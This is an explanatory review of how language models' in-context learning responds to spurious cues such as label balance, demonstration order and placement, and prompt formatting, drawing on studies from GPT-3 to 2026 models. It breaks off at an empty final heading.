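# Sensitivity of in-context learning to spurious cues in prompts and demonstrations

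## What is in-context learning, and what makes a cue in a prompt spurious?

In-context learning is the ability of a language model to carry out a task from examples in its prompt, with its weights unchanged. The weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds to text. A user writes a few worked examples and adds a new case, and the model continues the pattern. Fine-tuning, the older way of adapting a model to a new task, changes the weights by further training on labelled data. In-context learning became widely known in 2020 with OpenAI's GPT-3.

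The model's answers also depend on spurious cues, which are features of the prompt that are irrelevant to the task, such as which label appears most often, which example comes last, how the text is laid out, or a stray word that happens to appear with one label. Larger models do better on most in-context learning tasks, but this could be either because they are better at working out the intended task or because they are better at using any cue in the prompt.

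### From a prompt to a label

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. It learns to do this in pretraining, the first phase of training, by predicting the next token across a very large body of text. To use the model as a classifier, a user has to write a prompt whose natural continuation is the answer.

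*Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example with film reviews. The first line of the prompt is "Input: Subpar acting. Sentiment: Negative". The second has the same layout and labels "Beautiful film" as "Positive". The last line gives the input "Amazing" and ends at "Sentiment:", where the model has to supply the label. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the model gives "Positive" a probability of 0.30 and "Negative" 0.10, and spreads the remaining 0.60 over thousands of other tokens. Only the two labels count. Rescaled to sum to one, their probabilities are 0.75 and 0.25, so the prediction is "Positive".

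Each worked example in such a prompt is a demonstration, made up of an input and its label. "Positive" and "Negative" are the label words, and "Amazing" is the query. The format is the template they all fit into, including the field names, colons, line breaks and capital letters. A prompt with demonstrations is few-shot (this one is two-shot), while a zero-shot prompt has none, leaving the model only the template and perhaps an instruction to guide it.

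Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, write the procedure as a formula. Let *c*(*D*, *x*) be the prompt built from the demonstrations *D* and the query *x*, and let *v*(*y*) be the label word for class *y*. The classifier is then

f(x; D) = argmax_y p( v(y) | c(D, x) )

which picks the class whose label word is most probable given the whole prompt. The separators and the order of the lines are part of *c*(*D*, *x*) just as the reviews are, and nothing in the formula keeps them from affecting the result. When Zhao and colleagues replaced "Amazing" with the string "N/A", which has no sentiment at all, GPT-3 still scored it 61.8% Positive.

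Experiments compare models of different scale, meaning mainly the number of weights, or parameters. *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* (Wei et al., 2023) used Google's PaLM at 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, three versions that are convenient to compare because they share their training data and procedure. Experiments also compare models before and after instruction tuning, which is further training on many tasks phrased as instructions. Instruction tuning changes the weights, so it is not in-context learning, but it affects how a model later treats demonstrations.

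### What counts as spurious

In statistics, a correlation is spurious when it is not causal, for instance because a third factor drives both variables. Machine learning researchers use the word more loosely. Bell and Wang (2024) reviewed the literature in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* and found very few papers that used a causal definition. Most researchers judged a correlation by its effect on the system they were trying to build.

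Bell and Wang discuss a model trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. It learned to use the position of a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image, because both the token's position and the rate of disease differed between hospitals. They list four objections to this: the token is irrelevant to the diagnosis, the correlation may fail at another hospital, no physician would use the token, and a wrong diagnosis could hurt a patient. These objections often apply together, but they call for different tests and remedies.

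A spurious cue in a prompt is a feature that affects the answer but is not part of the intended task. Experimenters usually detect such a cue by changing the feature, keeping the task the same, and checking whether accuracy falls. Whether a feature is spurious therefore depends on what the user intends. The length of a review is a spurious cue if the user wants to know the review's sentiment, but not if the user wants to separate short reviews from long ones. The order of demonstrations can also be part of the task. Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, distinguish reorderings that preserve the task from those that change it, and include a control prompt in which the first demonstration matters because of its position.

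The cues that researchers have studied are of three kinds:

- **The statistics of the demonstrations.** Three of four examples may carry the label "Positive", or the last two may both be "Negative".
- **The form of the text.** This covers spacing, separators, capitalisation and field names, and also the choice of label words, some of which are far more common in the pretraining text than others.
- **Features of the inputs that happen to go with a label.** All the positive reviews may be about films, or end in an exclamation mark, or contain a word that an experimenter has planted there.

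Label counts and format stay the same across queries, so they typically bias all the answers in one direction. A spurious feature of the inputs affects only the queries that have it. It is also harder to notice, because a model that relies on it will score well as long as the feature coincides with the same label in the test inputs.

### Recognising a task and learning one

Demonstrations can help a model in two ways, which Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, set out to separate. In task recognition, the model identifies a familiar task from the general look of the inputs and the set of labels, then applies what it absorbed in pretraining. A few film reviews and the words "Positive" and "Negative" are enough for that. In task learning, the model picks up the mapping itself from the way inputs and labels are paired. Under pure recognition the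 pairing is irrelevant, and the prediction depends only on two separate lists:

p( y | x, {(xᵢ, yᵢ)} ) = p( y | x, {xᵢ}, {yᵢ} )

Shuffling the labels among the demonstrations would then change nothing.

Pan and colleagues tested this on 16 classification datasets with GPT-3 and two model families from Meta, LLaMA and OPT, at sizes from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. Correct labels let a model use both recognition and learning, while labels picked at random from the task's label set leave only recognition. To isolate learning, they removed any hint about the task from the template and replaced the label words with arbitrary symbols such as numbers. They reassigned the symbols to classes for every prompt because they had noticed that even "0" leans towards the negative class.

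With random labels, accuracy barely changed with model size or the number of demonstrations. The smallest GPT-3 model scored about 10 points above chance with eight demonstrations, and larger models did little better. With arbitrary symbols, small models mostly did worse than with random labels, but accuracy rose steeply with model size, and the largest models beat their own random-label scores once they had more than 16 demonstrations. Accuracy rose less steeply on harder tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

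The two abilities may not be fully separate. Pan and colleagues concede that a model given arbitrary symbols might be matching the pattern to a concept from pretraining, which would make "learning" an advanced form of recognition. However, *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning via Attention Head Analysis* (Yang, Cho and Inoue, 2025) offers some support for the distinction. It examined attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text, in Llama 3, Qwen and Yi models. The heads that steer the model towards the set of labels were largely different from those that steer it towards the correct label within the set.

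A model that only recognises tasks ignores how the demonstrations pair inputs with labels, so a coincidence between a feature and a label cannot mislead it. The number of times each label appears can still affect its predictions, and it cannot follow a user who wants an unusual labelling. Task learning lets a model follow such a user, but also lets it pick up any accidental pattern in the pairs.

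### Demonstrations as evidence

When should a few examples outweigh what a model absorbed in pretraining? Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, offer an answer from probability theory. To predict the next word of a document, a model has to infer what sort of document it is. A biography, for instance, tends to move from name to nationality to occupation. Given the prompt "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", "Marie Curie was", the same inference picks out the relation between name and nationality, and the model continues with "Polish". Formally, the prediction is an average over possible tasks, or concepts, each weighted by its probability given the prompt:

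p(output | prompt) = ∫ p(output | concept, prompt) p(concept | prompt) d(concept)

With two candidate tasks *A* and *B* and independent demonstrations *d*₁ to *d*ₙ, Bayes' rule reduces to a sum. The posterior log-odds equal the prior log-odds plus the evidence from each demonstration:

log [ p(A | D) / p(B | D) ] = log [ p(A) / p(B) ] + Σᵢ log [ p(dᵢ | A) / p(dᵢ | B) ]

In the film review example, task *B* is the ordinary one, in which good reviews get the label "Positive", and task *A* reverses the labels. Reversed labelling is rare in ordinary text, so we give *A* a prior probability of 1%, which makes its prior log-odds ln(0.01/0.99), or −4.60. To allow for careless labelling, we assume that a label follows the rule 90% of the time under either task. A good review marked "Negative" is then nine times as probable under *A* as under *B*, so it adds ln 9, or 2.20, to the log-odds of *A*.

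| Reversed demonstrations | Log-odds of the reversed task | Probability of the reversed task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4.60 | 1% |
| 1 | −2.40 | 8% |
| 2 | −0.20 | 45% |
| 3 | 2.00 | 88% |
| 4 | 4.19 | 99% |

Three odd labels in a row suggest a rule, whereas a single one looks like a mistake. This evidence depends on consistency. If one of four demonstrations has the ordinary label, it subtracts 2.20 from the log-odds and the probability drops back to 45%. With two of each, the probability returns to its initial 1%. So a model that follows flipped labels, meaning label words that an experimenter has systematically swapped, need not be malfunctioning, and on these assumptions it is right to follow them.

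The formula also implies that the order of the demonstrations should make no difference, because a sum is the same in any order, and that the format should matter less as examples accumulate. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (Tong, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) shows that an instruction shared by the whole prompt counts as one piece of evidence however many times it is repeated, whereas the evidence from the demonstrations keeps growing. Under the paper's assumptions, the error from uncertainty about the task shrinks exponentially with the number of examples. Irregularities that differ from one demonstration to the next, such as scattered typing errors, are more troublesome because their effects can also add up.

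This account is idealised. Xie and colleagues prove their result for artificial text from a mixture of hidden Markov models, which are simple processes that move between hidden states and emit a token at each step. They assume that the model fits its pretraining data perfectly, that the task in the prompt was among those behind the data, and that it is distinct enough from the other tasks. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) points out that the result is not a theorem about arbitrary prompts in natural language. The theory also describes task recognition better than learning, since the model selects from tasks it already knows. *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning* (2024) tries to cover both with a Bayesian model in which the pretraining tasks form groups, but works it out for linear functions rather than text.

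Real models break the rule about order. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested one consequence of the rule, which is that a model's average prediction should not change after it generates further observations of its own. They gave models including Llama 2, Mistral and GPT-3.5 the results of 50 coin flips. Predictions mostly stayed within the expected range when the models generated 25 more flips, but drifted out of it more often when they generated 100. Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian. Chlon and colleagues accept that exact Bayesian prediction is ruled out, but ask how much worse the models' predictions are as a result. After 256 random symbols, the predictions of two Qwen2.5 models were only 0.011 to 0.039 bits per symbol worse than those of an ideal Bayesian learner (one fair coin flip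 carries one bit). That is a small difference, though long runs of random symbols are a much easier case than four film reviews.

Real models also seem to discount later examples. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) found that evidence in Llama-3.1-8B grows more slowly than the number of demonstrations *N*, roughly as *N* to a power below one. If that power were one half, the reversed task in the table would need five demonstrations to pass 50%, while the ideal learner needs three. Their curve predicts the model's answers closely, including on a sentiment task with permuted labels. But they fitted it to averages over many prompts, so it describes the overall trend better than the response to any single prompt, which is where spurious cues cause errors.

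### What the demonstrations leave open

In the Bayesian account, Tong and colleagues assume that any two candidate tasks would produce different demonstrations, but this condition often fails in practice. How fast the error shrinks depends on the rival task that is hardest to tell apart from the intended one. If two rules fit every demonstration equally well, their likelihood ratio is 1 for each example, and its logarithm is zero. More examples of the same sort therefore don't help distinguish the rules, and the choice between them depends entirely on the model's prior.

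Si and colleagues construct a prompt in which every input labelled "1" is a positive film review and every input labelled "0" is a negative restaurant review. The labels could stand for sentiment or for topic. A positive restaurant review would separate the two rules, but the prompt doesn't include one. Either rule labels every demonstration correctly, and only the user knows which feature is spurious.

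Short prompts are nearly always ambiguous in this way. In the two-shot prompt about films, "Subpar acting" has 13 characters, counting spaces, and "Beautiful film" has 14. A rule that labels anything of 14 characters or more "Positive" and anything shorter "Negative" fits both demonstrations, but it labels "Amazing" as "Negative".

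## How do label counts and the order of examples sway the answer?

The labels in a few-shot prompt can bias a prediction toward one answer even when the task is clear. Zhao and colleagues measured this in GPT-3 with SST-2, a dataset of sentences from film reviews, about half positive and half negative. They drew ten sets of four labelled sentences and tried all 24 orders of each set. In the smallest version of GPT-3 they used, with 2.7 billion parameters, changing only the order could move accuracy from 54.3%, little better than guessing, to 93.4%.

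The order of the demonstrations affected accuracy even when there were only two. The model classified 88.5% of the test sentences correctly when a negative review came before a positive one, but only 51.3% when the same two reviews were swapped.

These figures are out of date, and later models are much steadier on a task this simple. But Zhao and colleagues traced the instability to three biases, and researchers still find at least two of them, in weaker form, in recent models.

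### Three biases in GPT-3

Majority-label bias is the tendency to predict the label that appears most often among the demonstrations. When a sentiment prompt had more positive than negative examples, GPT-3 labeled far too many of the test sentences positive. The extreme case is a prompt with a single demonstration, where only one label appears. On DBPedia, a dataset of short descriptions in 14 topics, adding a single demonstration lowered the 2.7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 36.0% to 25.9%, because the model kept predicting that demonstration's topic.

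The model also favored answers from the demonstrations when there was no fixed list of labels. In a fact-retrieval test, it had to complete statements such as "Obama was born in". After four demonstrations, 50.2% of its answers repeated one from the demonstrations, although a repeat was correct only 24.7% of the time.

Recency bias is the tendency to predict the label nearest the end of the prompt. A balanced prompt with two positive examples followed by two negative ones made GPT-3 answer "Negative" much more often than "Positive". Recency could even outweigh the majority label, as nearly 90% of predictions were negative when three positive examples were followed by a single negative one. On fact retrieval tasks, the model overused the answers from the third and fourth demonstrations nearly twice as much as those from the first and second.

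Common-token bias is a model's tendency to favour label words that were frequent in its pretraining text, so it appears even in a prompt with no demonstrations. DBPedia has equal numbers of each topic, yet GPT-3 predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist". Across the 14 topics, the correlation between how common a topic's name is on the web and how often GPT-3 predicted it was 0.67, which leaves more than half of the variation between topics unexplained.

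### A shift in the decision threshold

Zhao and colleagues found that the three biases together usually shift the model's probabilities towards one label for every input. In one example, a sentiment prompt made GPT-3 assign a high probability to "Positive" for both good and bad reviews. The good reviews still scored higher than the bad ones, so the model could tell them apart, but the usual cut-off of 0.50 was too low. Raising it to 0.68 gave 94% accuracy with the same prompt and model.

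In log-odds, the scale used above for weighing two candidate tasks, the bias is a constant added to the evidence from each review:

log [ p(Positive | x) / p(Negative | x) ] = e(x) + b

Here *e*(*x*) is the evidence in review *x*, and *b* is the push from the prompt and the label words. A cut-off of 0.68 corresponds to *b* = ln(0.68/0.32), or 0.75. If the model gives a review a 60% probability of "Positive", the log-odds are 0.41. Subtracting 0.75 leaves −0.35, a probability of 41%, so the corrected answer is "Negative". A review that scores 95% has log-odds of 2.94 and stays positive after the correction. A constant push therefore changes the answer only where the evidence is weak, so the same push should do less harm to a model that reads reviews well.

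Some of this push may be justified. If a user picks demonstrations at random from a pile of reviews, three positives out of four suggest that positive reviews are more common. An observer who initially treated every proportion of positives from 0 to 1 as equally likely would now estimate it at (3 + 1)/(4 + 2), or two thirds, and should favour "Positive" by log-odds of ln 2, or 0.69. The label count is then evidence about the task, and it becomes a spurious cue only if the user chose the examples for another reason, such as clarity.

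Recency bias has no such defence, because the order of independently chosen examples carries no evidence about the task.

### Do good orders transfer between models?

An order of examples that works well for one model may not work well for another. *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them* (Lu, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) tested all 24 orders of four examples with balanced labels on GPT-2 and GPT-3 models with 0.1 to 175 billion parameters. One order gave 88.7% accuracy in the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 but 51.6% in the 0.8-billion version. The rankings of the 24 orders for GPT-3 at 2.7 billion and at 175 billion parameters had a correlation of 0.05, so the ranking for one model was almost no help in predicting the ranking for the other.

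Lu and colleagues then compared only the six possible label patterns, such as positive, positive, negative, negative. These rankings did not carry over between models either. This suggests that recency bias is not a full explanation, because if every model leaned towards the last label to a similar degree, the same patterns should have done badly in every model.

The failing orders all led the model to put a large majority of the test inputs into one class, which fits the idea of a shifted threshold. However, when Lu and colleagues applied Zhao and colleagues' correction, contextual calibration, to the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2, accuracy rose but still varied widely between orders, so a uniform shift was evidently not the only problem.

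The obvious way to choose an order is to try several on labelled test data, but a user with only four labelled examples has none to spare. Lu and colleagues had the model write its own test inputs instead:

1. Put the examples in each of the 24 orders and let the model continue each prompt, so that it writes new reviews in the same format.
2. Pool the new reviews and throw away the labels the model gave them, since these may be wrong.
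3. Classify the pooled reviews under each order and score the order by how evenly the predictions spread over the classes.
4. Keep the four orders with the highest scores.

Their main score, global entropy, uses the share *p*ᵥ of pooled inputs that receive label *v*:

GlobalE = − Σᵥ pᵥ log pᵥ

Suppose one order makes the model call 90 of 100 generated reviews positive, and another makes it call 55 positive. The entropy of the predicted labels is 0.33 for the first order and 0.69 for the second, close to the maximum of ln 2 for two classes. A second score, local entropy, averages the model's uncertainty over the individual inputs, so orders that make the model extremely confident about every input score low.

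Across 11 classification tasks, selecting orders by global entropy improved on the average order by a relative 13%, and selecting by local entropy improved on it by 9.6%. The gain was largest where order mattered most. On SST-2, selection raised the accuracy of the 0.8-billion-parameter GPT-2 from 74.5% to 84.8%, compared with 88.9% for the four orders that were best in hindsight. Order hardly affected the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on SST-2, where it averaged 93.9% with or without selection and had a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of only 0.6 points. But order still mattered for the same model on a task of telling subjective sentences from objective ones, where its standard deviation was 7.3 points and selection raised its accuracy from 71.2% to 76.3%.

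Global entropy gives balanced predictions a high score even when the true classes are unbalanced. On a question-sorting dataset with unbalanced classes, using it lowered the smallest GPT-2's accuracy from 49.2% to 46.1%, though all the larger models improved slightly.

### Label counts in newer models

Majority-label bias survived the move to much stronger models. Xu, Janizek and colleagues (2025), in *BiasICL*, gave GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet medical images with diagnoses as demonstrations. They kept the number of examples fixed and raised the share of positive ones, meaning malignant skin lesions in one test and collapsed lungs in the other. The share of positive predictions rose almost in a straight line. (Claude declined to answer so many of the chest X-ray questions that Xu and colleagues left it out of that test.)

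The balance of labels within each group of patients also affected predictions. When the prompt showed more malignant lesions on one skin tone than on another, the models predicted malignancy more often for new patients with that skin tone, and the gap between groups reached about 30 percentage points. The gap between men and women in the chest X-rays was closer to 10 points. Xu and colleagues suggest that the effect was larger for skin tone because the models recognised it in a photograph much more reliably than they recognised sex in an X-ray, and they expect the effect to grow as models get better at recognising such groups. The label balance within a group is a useful cue if disease rates really differ between groups, but a harmful one if the difference comes from how someone happened to pick the examples.

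Label counts can also distort the evaluation of other models. Developers often use one language model to judge another's answers, and give it a few sample verdicts to follow. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026) used Llama-3.1-8B to decide whether answers to questions about videos matched a reference answer. They held the answers fixed and changed only the four sample verdicts. Human annotators accepted 56.5% of the answers in one dataset and 63.5% in the other.

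| Sample verdicts | Judge's acceptance rate, first dataset | Judge's acceptance rate, second dataset |
|---|---|---|
| One Yes, three No | 58.0% | 64.0% |
| Two of each (two sets) | 55.5% and 55.0% | 61.5% and 66.0% |
| Three Yes, one No | 86.0% | 83.0% |

Three Yes verdicts in the prompt raised the judge's acceptance rate to 20 to 30 points above the human rate, while three No verdicts did not lower it. In the first dataset, the Yes-heavy prompt led to 66 wrongful acceptances and 7 wrongful rejections among 200 answers. These 73 errors were within the range for the other prompts, 63 to 82. The judge wrongly accepted more answers but wrongly rejected fewer, as one would expect if its threshold for acceptance had shifted.

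Ahmad and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to a general leniency in model judges, which a Yes-heavy prompt adds to and a No-heavy prompt must first cancel. This is plausible, but the evidence is limited because the whole contrast depends on one Yes-heavy and one No-heavy set of examples, both reused across the two datasets. The Yes-heavy set also had a different mix of question types. When the prompt contained a single sample verdict, acceptance was 5 to 7 points higher if that verdict was Yes than if it was No. This supports the direction of the effect better than its size.

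### The order of examples in newer models

Order effects on accuracy have shrunk. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Order Matters*, tested GPT-5 nano and 14 open models of 0.5 to 27 billion parameters on classification, exam questions and mathematics. For each task they drew ten sets of examples and tried ten random orders of each. The standard deviation across orders averaged 2.0 points of accuracy. On a dataset of news topics it was 2.7 points, compared with the 7 to 12 points Lu and colleagues had reported for GPT-2, although the comparison is rough because the prompts differ. Changing the examples instead of their order gave a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so order still matters nearly as much as the choice of examples.

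Larger models were generally steadier. In the Qwen2.5 family, the standard deviation fell from 2.2 points at 0.5 billion parameters to 1.2 at 7 billion. But in Llama 3 it rose from 1.8 points at 1 billion parameters to 2.8 at 8 billion, and GPT-5 nano, at 2.3 points, was about as sensitive as the smallest Qwen model. Li and colleagues could find a nearly optimal order for a dataset by testing a few dozen orders on labelled examples, but the best order for one set of mathematics problems was no better than a random order on another.

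Accuracy can hide a good deal of movement, because some answers become right as others become wrong. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?*, counted changed predictions instead. Ordinal classification means sorting inputs into ranked classes, and their main test used film reviews with five classes from very negative to very positive. Each prompt had 25 demonstrations, five per class. They ran three tests, which they call probes, on ten commercial and open models in June 2026:

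- **Label order.** The numbers 1 to 5 run from very negative to very positive, and then the other way round. This probe is related to the answer-position bias that models show in multiple-choice tests.
- **Demonstration order.** The same 25 examples appear in their original order, in a random order, and sorted by class in ascending and in descending order.
- **Demonstration placement.** The examples come before the query, after it, or half on each side.

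The table shows the percentage of 200 test reviews whose predicted class changed. For the second and third probes, a review counts as changed if any arrangement changed its class.

| Model | Label order | Demonstration order | Placement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14.0% | 10.0% | 13.5% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 17.0% | 12.0% | 17.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.5% | 18.0% | 32.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.5% | 18.0% | 61.5% |
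| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.0% | 24.0% | 22.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 19.5% | 24.5% | 20.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 9.5% | 29.0% | 19.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 16.5% | 30.0% | 27.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 18.0% | 30.5% | 34.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 19.5% | 33.0% | 39.4% |

Reordering the demonstrations changed some of every model's answers, from one review in ten for Gemini 3.1 Pro to one in three for Llama 4 Maverick. The stronger Gemini model changed fewer answers than the weaker one, as did the stronger Claude model, though less clearly. The two DeepSeek models were equally unstable.

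These rates overstate the practical harm. Some changed answers may be corrections, and testing four arrangements gives an answer more chances to change than testing two. The five-class scale also creates borderline cases. When Wang and colleagues merged the classes into positive and negative for a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, the share of answers that changed with demonstration order fell by 36 to 47 percentage points.

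Some of the changes may also be noise. In the main test, Wang and colleagues always took the model's most probable token, so they attribute every change to position. They checked for noise only in a separate run of the label-order probe, with random sampling switched on. In that run, repeating an identical prompt changed between 0% and 16% of the answers. For Grok 4.3, Qwen3.7-Plus and both DeepSeek models, reversing the labels did not change significantly more answers than repeating the prompt. They did not run this check for demonstration order, so the high figures for DeepSeek and Grok are less secure than the 18% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which never changed its answer when a prompt was repeated.

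Lu and colleagues found that adding examples did little to make GPT-2 less sensitive to their order, and newer results seem to conflict. *Seeing the Unseen* (2026) uses Mistral-7B to detect advertisements for illegal goods and services, and measures performance with F1, a score that combines missed cases and false alarms. The standard deviation of F1 across random orders fell from 4.8 points with 8 examples to 0.6 with 64. But Wang and colleagues found Qwen3-8B less sensitive to order with one example per class than with five.

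The type of reordering probably explains the difference. A random shuffle of 64 examples almost always leaves both labels near the end of the prompt. Sorting by class puts a block of one label there, and the block gets longer as examples are added. *Seeing the Unseen* also found that grouping 32 or more examples by class lowered accuracy, and that the model raised many more false alarms when the block of illicit advertisements came last. Recency bias can therefore persist even when shuffling the examples seems to have little effect. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) reports that order sensitivity fades with more examples in ordinary classification, but not when the demonstrations contain worked reasoning.

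Some models seem to have learned to counteract a bias towards the last label. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) identifies attention heads that cancel this bias. When the researchers disabled those heads, a model favoured whichever label came last.

### Moving the demonstrations within the prompt

Wang and colleagues took their placement probe from *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt* (Cobbina and Zhou, 2025). A prompt to a chat model usually has two parts, a system prompt with standing instructions and then the user's message. Cobbina and Zhou kept five demonstrations in a fixed order and moved the whole block to the start or end of either part, in ten open models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters.

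On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many school and university subjects, the models averaged 33.6% without demonstrations, 45.2% with demonstrations after the question, and about 69% with demonstrations before it. The three positions before the question did not differ significantly. Individual answers were less stable than averages. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, moving the demonstrations from the start of the user's message to the start of the system prompt changed over 20% of the answers of a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3, and under 10% for the 70-billion version.

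Putting demonstrations after the query changes the prompt more drastically than reordering them. In Wang and colleagues' version, the prompt then ends with a labeled example, and the blank the model should fill is far above. The task is the same, but the model must first work out which review still needs an answer. This may account for part of the 61.5% in the table for Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose accuracy fell by 26 points when the examples came last. Current models can overcome this difficulty, since Gemini 3.1 Pro changed only 13.5% of its answers across the three placements.

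Larger models were less sensitive to placement on most of Cobbina and Zhou's tasks. But on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, moving the examples changed more than half of the 72-billion-parameter Qwen's answers. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 did best on GSM8K with the examples at the very end, which was the worst position for most models on MMLU. Cobbina and Zhou suggest two causes for the effect of placement. Language models process each token using only the text before it, which could give early material more influence, and the conversations used in instruction tuning tend to keep demonstrations in fixed places. They tested neither idea, but the second would help explain why the best position differs between models.

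## How much can formatting alone change the result?

In experiments, formatting changes that leave the question the same, such as replacing "Passage: … Answer: …" with "PASSAGE: … ANSWER: …", have moved a model's accuracy by anything from under one percentage point to more than 70. The size of the effect depends on the model, the formats compared, and how the experimenters scored the answers.

### FormatSpread

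Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, built FormatSpread to measure how sensitive models are to prompt formatting. They tested LLaMA-2, Falcon and GPT-3.5, which are now several generations old, so the figures are mainly of historical interest, but their definition of a harmless change is still useful.

They wrote a small grammar for prompts. A field consists of a descriptor such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon, and a slot for text. Another string, perhaps a line break or two vertical bars, connects one field to the next. Lists of answer options have further rules for numbering and brackets. Two formats are equivalent if they differ only in capitalisation and in these connecting strings. So "Passage: … || Answer: …" is equivalent to a version with the descriptors in capitals on separate lines, but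 not to "Text: … || Reply: …", which uses different descriptors. Extra rules exclude layouts that nobody would write.

The spread of a model on a task is its accuracy under the best format minus its accuracy under the worst:

spread = maxᵢ acc(pᵢ) − minᵢ acc(pᵢ)

Testing 320 formats on 1,000 questions each would take 320,000 queries for a single task. FormatSpread saves most of them with Thompson sampling, a method for dividing a limited number of trials among uncertain options:

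1. For each format, keep a probability distribution over its true accuracy, wide at first and narrower as results come in.
2. Draw one value at random from every distribution.
3. Test the format with the highest draw on a small batch of new questions, and update its distribution.
4. Repeat until half the budget is gone, then search for the worst format in the same way, reusing the earlier results.

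Sclar and colleagues tested the effect of formatting on 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks. They drew ten random formats per task and kept the demonstrations and their order fixed, since these also affect results. The median spread was 7.5 points. For a fifth of the tasks, the spread was at least 15 points in every LLaMA-2 setting. The largest spread was 76 points, with the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2. GPT-3.5 had a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56 across 320 formats.

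Performance still varied widely between formats when the model had 70 billion parameters instead of 7, when the prompt had five demonstrations instead of one, and when the model was instruction-tuned. A good format for one model was often a poor one for another, so the choice of format could change which model scored higher. When one of the 13- and 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 models led the other by at least two points under one format, it trailed by at least two points under a second format 14% of the time.

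The gap between the best and worst formats grows with the number of formats tried, and one bad format can determine it. If accuracies followed a bell curve, ten formats would typically span about three standard deviations, so a 7.5-point spread would correspond to a standard deviation of roughly 2.4 points. That is close to the 2.0 points that Li and colleagues found for reordering examples in newer models. The typical effect of format was therefore modest, and the headline figure of 76 points is an extreme case.

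### Changing only the separator

Two years later, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested an even smaller change in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*. They varied only the character between demonstrations, trying 30 punctuation marks and symbols, including the line break. They tested instruction-tuned models on three multiple-choice benchmarks: MMLU, ARC-Challenge (science), and CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge). The table gives the gap in percentage points between the best and worst separators.

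| Model | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.5 | 1.8 | 5.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.3 | 5.8 | 29.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 29.4 | 10.5 | 16.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 16.1 | 2.6 | 40.0 |

Gemma-2-9B, for instance, answered 60.2% of the MMLU questions correctly with an exclamation mark between the examples and 30.8% with a question mark. Su and colleagues conclude that scale does not solve the problem, but the results are mixed. Moving from the 8-billion-parameter Llama to the 70-billion-parameter one narrowed the gap slightly on MMLU and by more than half on ARC-Challenge, and widened it only on CommonsenseQA.

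Some of these gaps come from a single character. On CommonsenseQA, Gemma scored 65.0% with the question mark and between 79.0% and 81.4% with each of the other 29 separators. GPT-4o, which Su and colleagues tested only on MMLU, ranged from 33.0% with the question mark to 78.6% with the at sign, a gap of 45.6 points. Excluding the question mark and the colon still leaves a large gap of 17.6 points.

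Some of the worst separators are ones that few people would choose. Line breaks made up 67% of the separators that Su and colleagues counted in an instruction-tuning dataset. Llama-3.1-8B scored about 51% on CommonsenseQA with a line break or an exclamation mark, and no more than 37% with any other separator. But the most common separator is not always the best, since GPT-4o scored slightly below its own average with line breaks.

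More demonstrations did not remove the effect. Su and colleagues replaced the label words in Banking77, a set of customer messages to a bank, with arbitrary codes, so the model had to learn the classes from the demonstrations. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy could range from 20% to 80% depending on whether a space or a line break separated the demonstrations, and a large difference remained from two demonstrations to ten.

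To look for the cause, Su and colleagues used a task in which the prompt lists key-value pairs and the model has to return the value of one key. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy ranged from 0% to 95% depending on the separator. The requested key received a 25% higher attention score with line breaks than with spaces, and they infer that a good separator steers attention to the relevant part of the prompt. However, they computed the score by feature ablation, which removes a piece of the input and records how much the output changes. Removing the requested key will change the output more when the model is succeeding at the lookup, so the higher score may be a result of success rather than its cause.

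One of the two remedies tested was fine-tuning a 3-billion-parameter Llama on conversations with randomly varied separators, which brought no consistent gain. This was a weak test, because the same model fine-tuned in the ordinary way had gaps of only 1.2 to 2.2 points, so there was little sensitivity left to remove.

The other remedy was a line at the top of the prompt naming the separator. It raised average accuracy for all three models on all three tests, by as much as 27.9 points for Llama-3.1-8B on CommonsenseQA. The gap between the best and worst separators narrowed in only five of the nine model-test combinations, and for Llama-3.1-8B on CommonsenseQA it widened from 29 to 46 points. Su and colleagues describe the higher averages as greater robustness, but the instruction seems to have helped the models understand the prompt without making the choice of separator irrelevant.

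### Sensitivity that comes from the scoring

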